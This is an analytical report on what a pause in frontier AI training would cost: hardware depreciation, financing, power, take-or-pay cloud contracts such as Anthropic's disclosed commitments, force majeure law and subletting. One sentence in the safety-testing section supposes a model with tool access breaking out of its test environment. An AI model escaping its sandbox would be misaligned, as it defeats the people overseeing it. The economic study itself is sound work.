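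Idle chips cost their owner at least as much when they hold their value, since the owner still forgoes the work they could do. Cottier and colleagues' rate assumes steady technical progress and leaves out scarcity, which seems to have affected prices more in 2026. If supply catches up, prices could fall faster than their rate, because they measured progress at only one numerical precision and left out the additional gains from newer, lower-precision formats.

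### What the money costs

The owner has to finance the $44 billion, and even Alphabet, among the richest companies in the world, no longer covers its building programme from its own operations. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business generated. In the same quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock.

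Interest on debt is the easier part to see, and the rate depends heavily on the borrower. In 2025 CoreWeave sold five-year notes paying 9.25%, while the bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, backed by Meta's commitments as tenant, paid about 6.6%. An owner that had borrowed the whole $44 billion would pay $8.0 million a day in interest at the Hyperion rate and $11.2 million at CoreWeave's.

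Lenders also worry about what the chips will be worth if a borrower fails. In 2026 NVIDIA announced partnerships with six investment firms, meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and said that in some cases it might support the equipment's residual value for up to 25% of a deal. That should make borrowing cheaper, and it moves some of the risk of obsolescence to NVIDIA.

Shareholders' money also has a cost, though nobody sends an invoice for it. Shareholders could have invested in something else of similar risk, so they expect at least the return they would have earned there. They usually want more than lenders do, because lenders get paid first. If lenders supply 60% of the money at 6% and shareholders supply 40% and want 11%, the average cost of capital is 8%, ignoring the tax relief on interest.

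A young AI developer would probably face a higher rate than Alphabet. Epoch AI's cost model uses an average rate for the computer services industry, which may be too low for a company losing money and too high for one with Alphabet's credit.

### The annuity calculation

Depreciation and financing can be combined into one level payment, like the payment on a repayment mortgage. The owner needs a yearly amount, *P*, such that *n* payments, each discounted back to the present at the cost of capital *r*, add up to the purchase price *K*. (*K* stands here for a purchase price, not the daily carrying cost it stood for earlier.) The discounted payments add up to *P* × (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>) / *r*. Setting that equal to *K*, solving for *P* and dividing by the days in a year gives:

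**daily cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>) / 365**

An owner with an 8% cost of capital might buy $40 billion of equipment that lasts five years. Since 1.08<sup>−5</sup> is 0.681, the bottom of the fraction is 0.319, and 0.08 divided by 0.319 is 0.250. The owner needs $10.0 billion a year, or $27.4 million a day. Buildings costing $15 billion and lasting 20 years add $4.2 million a day by the same method, for a total of $31.6 million a day. If the equipment lasted only three years, the total would be $46.7 million a day.

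Those are round numbers chosen for illustration, and they are on the high side. Epoch AI's figures are $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the rest, and turning them into a daily cost requires a useful life for each and a cost of capital. Five years for the hardware follows the shorter life that Amazon adopted because of AI. The other $14 billion covers both buildings, for which Amazon allows up to forty years, and heavy equipment, for which it allows only ten to thirteen, according to the accounts reproduced by edgar.tools. Fifteen years is a reasonable compromise, because an AI data centre contains a great deal of electrical and cooling equipment. At an 8% cost of capital, the hardware costs $20.6 million a day and the rest $4.5 million, for a total of $25.1 million. Foxconn's $47 billion version would cost $26.9 million a day.

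Other choices of rate and hardware life give these daily totals for the $44 billion gigawatt:

| Cost of capital | Hardware lasts 3 years | Hardware lasts 5 years | Hardware lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $34.7 million | $23.5 million | $20.7 million |
| 8% | $36.4 million | $25.1 million | $22.3 million |
| 10% | $38.1 million | $26.7 million | $23.9 million |
| 12% | $39.9 million | $28.4 million | $25.6 million |

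Doubling the cost of capital from 6% to 12% adds about $5 million a day. Halving the hardware's life from six years to three adds about $14 million, so studying chip lifespans would probably improve the estimate more than studying interest rates. The three-year column also assumes that the hardware ends up worthless. If the owner could sell it for 38% of its cost, the value implied by Cottier and colleagues' rate, the daily figure at an 8% cost of capital would drop from $36.4 million to $26.8 million.

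A level payment doesn't show that a pause costs more when a cluster is new, because the owner has the most money tied up on the first day and recovers it over time. With straight-line depreciation and 8% charged on the remaining value, the $44 billion gigawatt cluster costs $28.6 million a day when new and $22.6 million at the start of its fifth year. If the hardware instead loses value as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the cost when new is nearly $39 million a day. That figure is hard to reconcile with 2026 rents, but it is the more relevant one if the chip shortage ends.

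### Power, upkeep and the daily total

A pause saves less on electricity than the size of these sites would suggest. Epoch AI assumes that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a gigawatt, that comes to $1.6 million a day. Rasgon and Foxconn both put the bill at $1.3 billion a year, or $3.6 million a day. Rasgon assumes a price of 15 cents, which produces that total only if the site draws the full gigawatt all year, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit. Even then, electricity costs little compared with the equipment.

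Pausing a run doesn't save the owner the whole electricity bill, because idle servers and their cooling plant still draw some power. Large customers also commonly pay for the capacity a utility reserves for them, separately from the energy they use, because the utility has already built the lines and substations to supply it. Some contracts set a minimum charge for this capacity. For example, under rules that Ohio's regulator approved in 2025, large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less.

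The amount the owner still pays during a pause will differ from site to site. Suppose a third of the $1.6 million is for reserved capacity, and idle machines draw a fifth of their working power. The pause then saves four fifths of the remaining two thirds, or about $0.9 million a day, and the owner still pays nearly $0.8 million. If the contract required the owner to pay the whole bill regardless, the pause would cost only about $0.9 million a day more.

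The owner also keeps paying for maintenance, security, insurance, property tax and technicians. If these cost 1% of the building cost per year, an assumption that may be low, they add $1.2 million a day. Together with the power that the owner must still pay for, they raise the daily cost from $25.1 million to $27.0 million.

As a check, a typical gigawatt site owned by a large US cloud company costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt in Epoch AI's own model, down from $10.8 million in an earlier version based on older chips and a smaller site. That is $23.3 million a day for the gigawatt, including land, labour, maintenance, taxes, water and electricity in normal use. Subtracting the same $0.9 million of saved electricity leaves $22.4 million a day.

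| Assumed life of IT hardware | $44 billion site at 8% | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $38.3 million | $34.8 million |
| A little over five years (five in the first column) | $27.0 million | $22.4 million |
| Longest tested (six years and seven years) | $24.2 million | $18.3 million |

The model converts purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying IT hardware by 0.24 and facilities by 0.13. Those factors correspond to lives of about 5.3 and 12.4 years at an 8% cost of capital, or 5.7 and 15.4 years at 10%, so the assumptions are close to the ones above. But applying them to $30 billion of hardware and $14 billion of facilities gives $9.0 billion a year before electricity or upkeep, which is more than the model's $8.5 billion total for all costs. It must therefore use lower prices for equipment or buildings than Epoch AI's own $44 billion estimate. The difference is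 a fair indication of how uncertain outside estimates of a gigawatt's cost are.

Rental prices offer a rougher check. Foxconn's 3,557 racks would hold about 256,000 accelerators if each has 72, as the name of Nvidia's NVL72 rack suggests. The owner's cost of $26.9 million a day, before power and upkeep, then comes to $105 per accelerator, or about $4.40 an hour. Nvidia quotes cloud prices of $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for the B200, an older chip. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) prices downtime at the full rental rate, which makes sense for a customer who pays it but would overstate an owner's loss. Cottier and colleagues likewise found that cloud prices gave training costs about twice as high, on average, as their own method.

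On these numbers, leaving 50,000 Vera Rubin accelerators idle would cost about $5 million a day, three to four times Lee's estimate for the same number of chips. The two estimates cover different costs. Lee allowed $35,000 per accelerator, while Foxconn's total comes to about $184,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack, network, building and power supply.

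## What a developer owes for rented capacity it does not use

OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on machines that other companies own, so much of their bill during a pause is rent. Anthropic's contracts commit it to paying an average of about $194 million a day over the year from October 2026. Probably no more than about $140 million of that goes to uses other than serving customers, and training is only one of those uses. OpenAI has published no comparable figure.

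### How a take-or-pay contract works

Take-or-pay contracts were common in the natural gas industry long before cloud computing. A buyer promised to pay for a minimum quantity each year whether or not it took the gas, and the producer could borrow against that promise to drill wells. Cloud providers use the same kind of promise to finance data centres. But gas buyers could often collect the gas they had paid for in a later year, because it was still in the ground, whereas a developer cannot recover unused hours on a chip.

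A developer can commit itself in two ways. It can reserve a particular block of machines and pay for every hour, or it can promise to spend at least a certain amount with a provider over some period. If it spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, which the industry calls a true-up:

**true-up = minimum − actual spending, or zero if spending exceeds the minimum**

The two kinds of promise can produce different bills for the same pause. A reserved cluster that rents for $1 million a day costs $14 million over a 14-day pause. Suppose instead that the developer has promised to spend at least $365 million a year, planned to spend $400 million, and can hand machines back when it doesn't need them. The pause cuts its spending to $386 million, which is still above the minimum, so it saves the $14 million. If it had planned to spend exactly $365 million, it would pay the $14 million anyway.

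What the developer owes also depends on the period over which the minimum is measured. A growing developer can easily make up for two weeks of low use later if the minimum applies to a seven-year total, but not if it applies to each month separately.

Payment normally begins when the provider hands over working machines, so a developer that postpones a run before then may have some time to renegotiate. Many providers also want money in advance. In its 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave said that customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% of a contract's value. A prepayment lowers later bills, but the developer cannot get it back during a pause.

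Some contracts let the customer leave early for a fee. If two years remain at $1 million a day and the fee is 60% of the remaining rent, leaving costs $438 million. Ignoring interest and any other use for the machines, the fee is worth paying only if the developer expects the machines to sit idle for at least 438 days. No pause in 2026 lasted nearly that long.

Pausing a training run doesn't put a developer in default as long as it keeps paying for the capacity it rented. If it stops paying, it is in default, and the provider can usually cut off service, end the contract and sue for its losses. The developer's lenders may also have the right to demand early repayment.

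### Why the rent is the whole bill

Rent already includes the depreciation and financing costs that an owner would count separately, because it has to cover the provider's own costs. Adding them to the developer's rent would count them twice.

The $44 billion gigawatt site costs its owner about $27.0 million a day when idle and $27.9 million when running. If the owner charges 20% above the running cost, the rent is $33.5 million a day. Adding the owner's idle cost to that rent gives $60.5 million a day, which is 81% too high.

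The developer loses $33.5 million a day if it can't use the machines. Together, the developer and the provider lose $27.0 million a day, because the provider keeps its profit and saves some electricity.

The interest on Anthropic's leased chips is easy to count twice. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, another party is borrowing roughly $35 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of systems built around Google's TPUs and leasing them to Anthropic. The rent already covers the interest on that debt. Anthropic has separate arrangements for the data centres that house the systems, so the rent on the buildings is an extra cost.

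Anthropic can also borrow to pay rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, in place of cash for equipment rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, added to the debt every quarter, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". At 9%, $1 billion of rent deferred for three years would grow to $1.31 billion, including $0.31 billion of interest for paying late. An estimate of idle cost should count either the $1 billion when the rent falls due or the later repayment discounted to the same date, but not both.

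### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

The best public evidence on any developer's cloud contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. By November 17 it had amended the filing three times, and some of the totals had risen. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the original terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums. The daily figures below spread each cloud contract's minimum evenly over its term, although actual payments will probably start lower and rise.

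| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per day | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $45 million | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $30 million | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $18 million | The same kind of breach by Microsoft, or, for individual blocks of capacity, if Microsoft has not delivered them |
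| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $102 million once all capacity arrives | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

According to the filing, Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums "regardless of actual usage". It must pay Google and Amazon any shortfall, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. It is unclear from the published accounts how often either company measures the shortfall, and therefore whether a month of low spending would cost Anthropic anything extra.

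Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are the most expensive per day and the easiest to leave. The price has risen quickly from the $41 million a day reported in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. Cancelling requires 90 days' notice, so it would not help during a short pause. Anthropic would owe about $9 billion in rent over those 90 days at the full rate, and would then lose the machines.

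Anthropic has also agreed to take more Google TPU capacity, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions. Some other contracts may never take effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility.

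Even the prospectus doesn't name every supplier. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Adding it Up* (2026) that Akamai, another cloud company, had disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic. The prospectus does not attribute that commitment to Akamai.

### The next twelve months

By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totalled $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, or $194 million a day. By comparison, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or $107 million a day.

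Costs keep growing after that. EconoTimes reports projected costs of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so the average from October 2027 to December 2030 would be about $320 million a day. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

A slightly earlier version of the filing put the total for these commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Of the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months, only $4.3 billion was subject to such rights or conditions. Anthropic therefore has much less room to reduce its bill if it pauses now than if it pauses in 2029.

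According to Cape Fear Advisors, the filing's table of obligations puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others at $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. The table excludes leases that have not yet begun and contracts signed after September. With those included, Anthropic expects the commitments to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027.

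Subtracting that and the conditional $4.3 billion from $69.8 billion leaves $19.7 billion. This is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI if it gave notice on the earliest possible dates and left in April and May. If the filing includes only that amount for the SpaceXAI contracts, keeping the machines for the whole year would add well over $10 billion to the bill.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much of this computing goes to training, but its accounts allow a rough upper limit. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers over the same period at $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that was computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of the total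 expense, went to everything else. Applying the same share to $194 million gives about $142 million a day.

The $142 million for everything else also covers small experiments, safety research, testing and probably employees' own use of the models, so a pause in frontier training would stop less than that amount of computing. The share may also fall as the number of customers grows. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Anthropic's reported compute expense for all purposes and may be the company's entire research budget, including salaries.

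Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a significantly higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts. That is about $54 million a day. If a pause outlasted some of those commitments, Anthropic could move customers onto machines it had been using for training and let the short-term rentals end. It would then save the higher short-term price, even though the machines freed from training cost less.

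### OpenAI's contracts and its plans

OpenAI has no public registration statement, so outsiders must piece together its obligations from announcements and suppliers' disclosures. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total uses the contracts' face value, which in some cases is a maximum that OpenAI may never spend, and most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

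Outsiders can't calculate a reliable daily bill from that total without the payment schedules. Press reports in 2025 described the Oracle contract as lasting about five years from 2027. If payments were spread evenly, that contract alone would cost $164 million a day, but they probably won't be, because Oracle has to build much of the capacity first.

A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal gives a larger number, $856 billion, for its projected spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That averages $469 million a day. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, so it presumably plans to spend far less than the average this year and far more later. In February it had given investors a target of about $600 billion, although the two figures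 may not cover the same things.

OpenAI can cut any projected spending it hasn't signed contracts for, and a long pause might lead it to do so. The $856 billion and the $730.4 billion can't be added together, because the projection presumably includes payments due under the signed contracts before 2031. For a pause in the next year, the useful figure would be the minimum OpenAI owes over those 12 months, which it has not disclosed.

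### Who bears the loss

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer bears the loss from unused capacity until the contract ends or the customer runs out of money. After that, the supplier is exposed.

According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, committed take-or-pay contracts produced 96% of its revenue in 2024. The company borrowed heavily against these contracts to buy chips. A customer that leaves machines idle for a month still pays rent, which CoreWeave can use to make its loan payments. If the customer stops paying, CoreWeave still owes its lenders and has to find another renter.

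Oracle's leases can run longer than its customers' contracts. At the end of November 2025 it reported $248 billion in leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract reportedly lasts about five years. OpenAI would bear the cost of a pause during that time. If it then did not renew, Oracle would still owe its landlords rent for another decade or more.

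SpaceX is exposed much sooner. One unnamed customer accounted for $5.03 billion of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of the total, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. If Anthropic gave notice in early 2027, SpaceX could lose much of its revenue within months. It could use some of the returned machines to train its own models, but that would not replace Anthropic's payments.

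Some of the risk also falls on companies that guarantee the debt. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the financing for Anthropic's leased TPU systems if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom would then bear part of the loss, even though it does not decide when Anthropic pauses training.

### Whether a pause excuses payment

A developer that voluntarily paused training for safety would almost certainly still have to pay for the capacity it has rented. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft over a supplier's serious breach, but a customer's decision to stop training is not a breach by the supplier. The developer's safety policy doesn't change this, because the supplier never agreed to be bound by it.

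The developer could negotiate for a safety clause that lets it postpone minimum spending while a pause trigger applies. The undisclosed exceptions to Anthropic's true-up payments might include a similar provision, though there is no sign that they do. Suppliers would probably charge more for such a clause, since their lenders expect payment on a fixed schedule.

A developer has a better argument for not paying if a government ordered the pause, but it may still owe the rent. Many commercial contracts have a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. These clauses often list government orders as such events, but they also often exclude the duty to pay money. Even without that exclusion, an order to stop training doesn't prevent a company from paying rent.

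If a contract doesn't settle the matter, US courts can excuse a party under two doctrines. *Impracticability* applies when an unexpected event makes performance extremely difficult or illegal. *Frustration of purpose* applies when performance is still possible but such an event has destroyed the main reason for the contract. Courts apply both narrowly, and neither protects a party that caused the event.

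Commercial tenants made these arguments in court during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 a federal court in New York rejected the clothing chain Gap's claim that the pandemic and the closure orders had released it from its lease on Manhattan shops. In 2020 an Illinois bankruptcy court partly excused the restaurant Hitz from paying rent, because the governor had banned indoor dining and the lease's *force majeure* clause covered government orders. The restaurant could still use its kitchen for takeaway food and estimated that a quarter of the premises remained usable, so the court held that it owed at least a quarter of the rent.

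A developer ordered not to train could still use most clusters to serve customers, much as Hitz could still use its kitchen. A court that followed the Hitz reasoning might reduce the rent only for machines that had no other permitted use. Even the argument for that reduction is weak if the contract requires a minimum spend on general cloud services, because the developer could still spend the money on other services.

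The developer's case would be stronger if the government ordered the data centre itself to close, or banned the provider from supplying the developer. The provider would then be failing to deliver the capacity, and customers don't normally owe rent for machines they never receive. The developer's case would be weaker if the order followed its own security failure, since the provider could argue that the developer had brought the order on itself. A developer that has publicly warned that governments may need to slow AI development would also struggle to convince a court that the order was unforeseeable.

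### Whether the developer can sublet

A developer that still has to pay for idle machines may not be able to rent them to someone else. Standard cloud terms commonly prohibit customers from reselling the service, and equipment leases usually require the owner's permission to sublet. Providers set these limits because they want to know who is using their chips, have to comply with export controls, and don't want to compete with customers who offer the same machines at a discount.

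Large developers can negotiate different terms, but their cloud contracts are mostly secret. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing includes a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but not the cloud service agreements that set the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including the price per pod of chips.

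Rental contracts usually let a developer sell access to a model running on the rented machines, because that is one of the main reasons developers rent them. A developer without the right to sublet can therefore still earn money from paused capacity if it has enough customers of its own. Otherwise it needs the supplier's consent to sublet, and a supplier already receiving full rent has little reason to agree unless it gets a share of the proceeds.

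## Whether paused machines and staff find other work

A developer that keeps paying for paused machines will want to use them for other work. Pausing one frontier run probably frees 5% to 20% of a large developer's capacity, and the developer's own customers and researchers could use much of that within a few weeks. If a pause freed half the company's machines, finding work for them would be far harder.

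### How much capacity one run uses

Most of the computing behind a new model happens outside its final training run, the one that produces the released version. Researchers also test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) computing went to final runs. They took the number of arithmetic operations behind each released model and converted it into money:

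**cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilization. At 25% utilization, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on Nvidia's H800 chips takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour.

By this method, final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and without its video models the company's share falls to about 12%.

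The OpenAI figure is two years old, and reinforcement learning (RL) has become more important since. Its cost is also the hardest to estimate. Denain and Wu give RL's utilization as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another, and halving the utilization doubles the estimated cost. A share of 10% may therefore be too low for a company that now does a lot of RL.

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It ended the year with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI equates to about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates were 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic.

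If final runs still took 9.6% of R&D computing, they took about 5% of OpenAI's total computing. That is an average over a year, and runs are shorter than that. If OpenAI had done all its final training in three months, those runs would have occupied 19% of its machines during that time.

| What the pause stops | Share of capacity (*s*) | Power, out of 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, if spread evenly over the year | 5% | 0.09 GW |
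| Final runs, if packed into three months | 19% | 0.36 GW |
| All R&D | 50% | 0.95 GW |

The last row would be larger at Anthropic, where nearly three quarters of compute expense in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers.

### Serving customers

A developer can most readily use spare machines to run its own products. Answering a customer's question, known as inference, takes one server or one rack and doesn't need the costly network that joins a whole training cluster, so almost any training cluster can do it. The newest clusters are especially good at it. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that many large models run best on Nvidia's latest rack-sized systems, while older H100s can still be the best value for training.

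SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis shows that a site can be worth more to customers than to a training team. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use it for its Grok models. Signals took too long to reach two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network was ageing, and the building held several generations of chips. Anthropic rented all of it, more than 220,000 GPUs, and expected to have them within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

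Anthropic was moving into someone else's building, so a developer switching over machines it already runs should need less than a month, provided its models already run on that type of chip. If it trains on Google's TPUs and serves customers on Nvidia's GPUs, engineers have to adapt the serving software first. They may also have to open a closed network to customer traffic and copy a model's weights onto more machines, and security staff will want to check both changes. Distance is less of a problem than it was for SpaceX. A thousand miles of cable adds less than a fiftieth of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to write, although some customers need their data to stay in a particular country.

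Demand is the tighter limit, and it changed greatly during 2026. In May, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. Anthropic could have used almost any machine it was offered. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that by late November usage was still surging, but customers' spending had slowed sharply. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, and cheap open models were pulling prices down further. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. A developer that switched machines to serving customers then would have sold more output at a lower price.

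A developer would have trouble earning much from its paused machines in a short pause. It can raise usage limits in an afternoon, but subscribers on a flat monthly fee don't pay more for the extra use. New customers bring in money, but they take time to attract and will still expect service when training resumes and the developer wants its machines back.

### Experiments, safety tests and other runs

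Research is quicker to expand, because a developer's researchers usually want to run more experiments than their machines can handle. Epoch AI points out that experiments need a lot of computing, partly because researchers have to check that an idea still works at larger scales. Engineers can divide a big cluster into many small ones, and the machines stay inside the same security perimeter.

Researchers have presumably already started the experiments they think most promising, so each extra one run on the paused machines is likely to be worth less. Somebody also has to design it and interpret the result. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because machines sit idle between jobs and during failures and debugging. And if the company has paused because a model is becoming dangerously capable, the pause may extend to experiments meant to make it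 more capable.

That objection doesn't apply to safety testing, which is most needed during a pause. Most tests consist of running a model and examining what it does, so almost any machines that could serve customers can run them. Testers are more likely to run short of well-designed tests, and of people to interpret surprising results, than of chips. Some of the most useful tests may also have to wait. If the developer paused because a model with access to tools might break out of its test environment, the developer needs a more secure environment before running thousands of copies. New safeguards will take up some machines permanently, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

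Another training run would use the cluster for its intended purpose. Suppose a developer plans two 60-day runs, one after the other, and has to pause before the first. If the second is ready and the pause doesn't cover it, the developer can swap them and leave no machine idle. But the second run may be hard to get ready in time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why developers experiment before a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Starting early to keep the machines busy could mean spending tens of millions of dollars on a worse model. A pause on all frontier training would rule out the swap and leave only smaller models to train.

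### Subletting

Supply contracts often forbid a developer to sublet its machines. Even when subletting is allowed, most renters don't want machines that the developer may need back at any time.

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. Most contracts run at least six months, and large providers prefer a year or more. A developer that doesn't know when its pause will end can offer only short-term rentals, which are often providers' leftover capacity. Providers of these rentals usually set a fixed price and wait for customers, changing it only when too many machines are empty or all of them are full. A developer offering 50,000 chips for an unknown number of weeks would probably have to cut the price to rent them all out.

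The machines may not suit tenants either. AI developers typically rent in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts, about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They choose the storage and networking themselves and often take bare machines, without the software that smaller customers depend on. A tenant's code would also run on machines that had recently held a frontier model's weights, so the developer would have to wipe the machines and isolate them from its own systems, then wipe them again when the tenant left. A developer that had paused because of a security failure might reasonably decide not to rent to outsiders at all.

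Other companies are willing to rent idle chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. In November, startups that resell computing to run other people's models were finding it harder to get enough, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. These startups could take a few hundred chips at a time.

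A developer can rent out part of its capacity and keep training. SpaceX's registration statement, quoted in Willison (2026), says the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts have a 90-day notice period, which suits a company that can spare machines for months. A developer hoping to resume in two weeks would need tenants who could leave within hours, and those tenants would expect a discount.

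An asking price from November gives an idea of what subletting might recover. Anthropic had decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, from SpaceX. SpaceX was offering them to others for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour, according to a SemiAnalysis note to clients reported in Chinese by 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. That was 23% below the market price of $6.53 recorded by Ornn, which publishes an index of computing prices. The Ornn figure comes from a Chinese news report posted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

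Suppose a developer pays $6.53 an hour for each of 50,000 such chips, or $7.8 million a day, and pauses for 60 days. The developer spends 20 days finding a tenant and handing over the machines, then rents them out for the remaining 40 days at $5 per chip per hour. This recovers $240 million of the developer's $470 million rent, or 51%, before any broker's fee. A 14-day pause would recover nothing because it would end before the handover was complete.

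### Shortage and surplus in the same autumn

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, to protect capacity for existing users of its Astra models. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper plans and its service for software developers stayed open. Less than three months later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI startups quietly trying to offload servers. A broker cited in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) said one well-known startup was reselling capacity although its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their clusters whenever they weren't training on them.

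Rental prices help reconcile the two. The price rises in the table come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian translation by Сизов (2026) of a TechCrunch article, and the price falls come from the report posted by SpaceX资讯. The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Price per chip-hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn | $6.38, early September | $8.92, early December | +40% |
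| B200, SemiAnalysis | $5.52, early September | $6.62, early December | +20% |
| B200, Ornn | About $9.95, November 8 | $9.07, late November | −9% |
| H200, Ornn | About $7.77, November 11 | $6.53, late November | −16% |
| B300, Ornn | About $14.30, mid-October | $10.87, late November | −24% |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | $15 to $15.50 | $10 to $12, late November | −20% to −35% |

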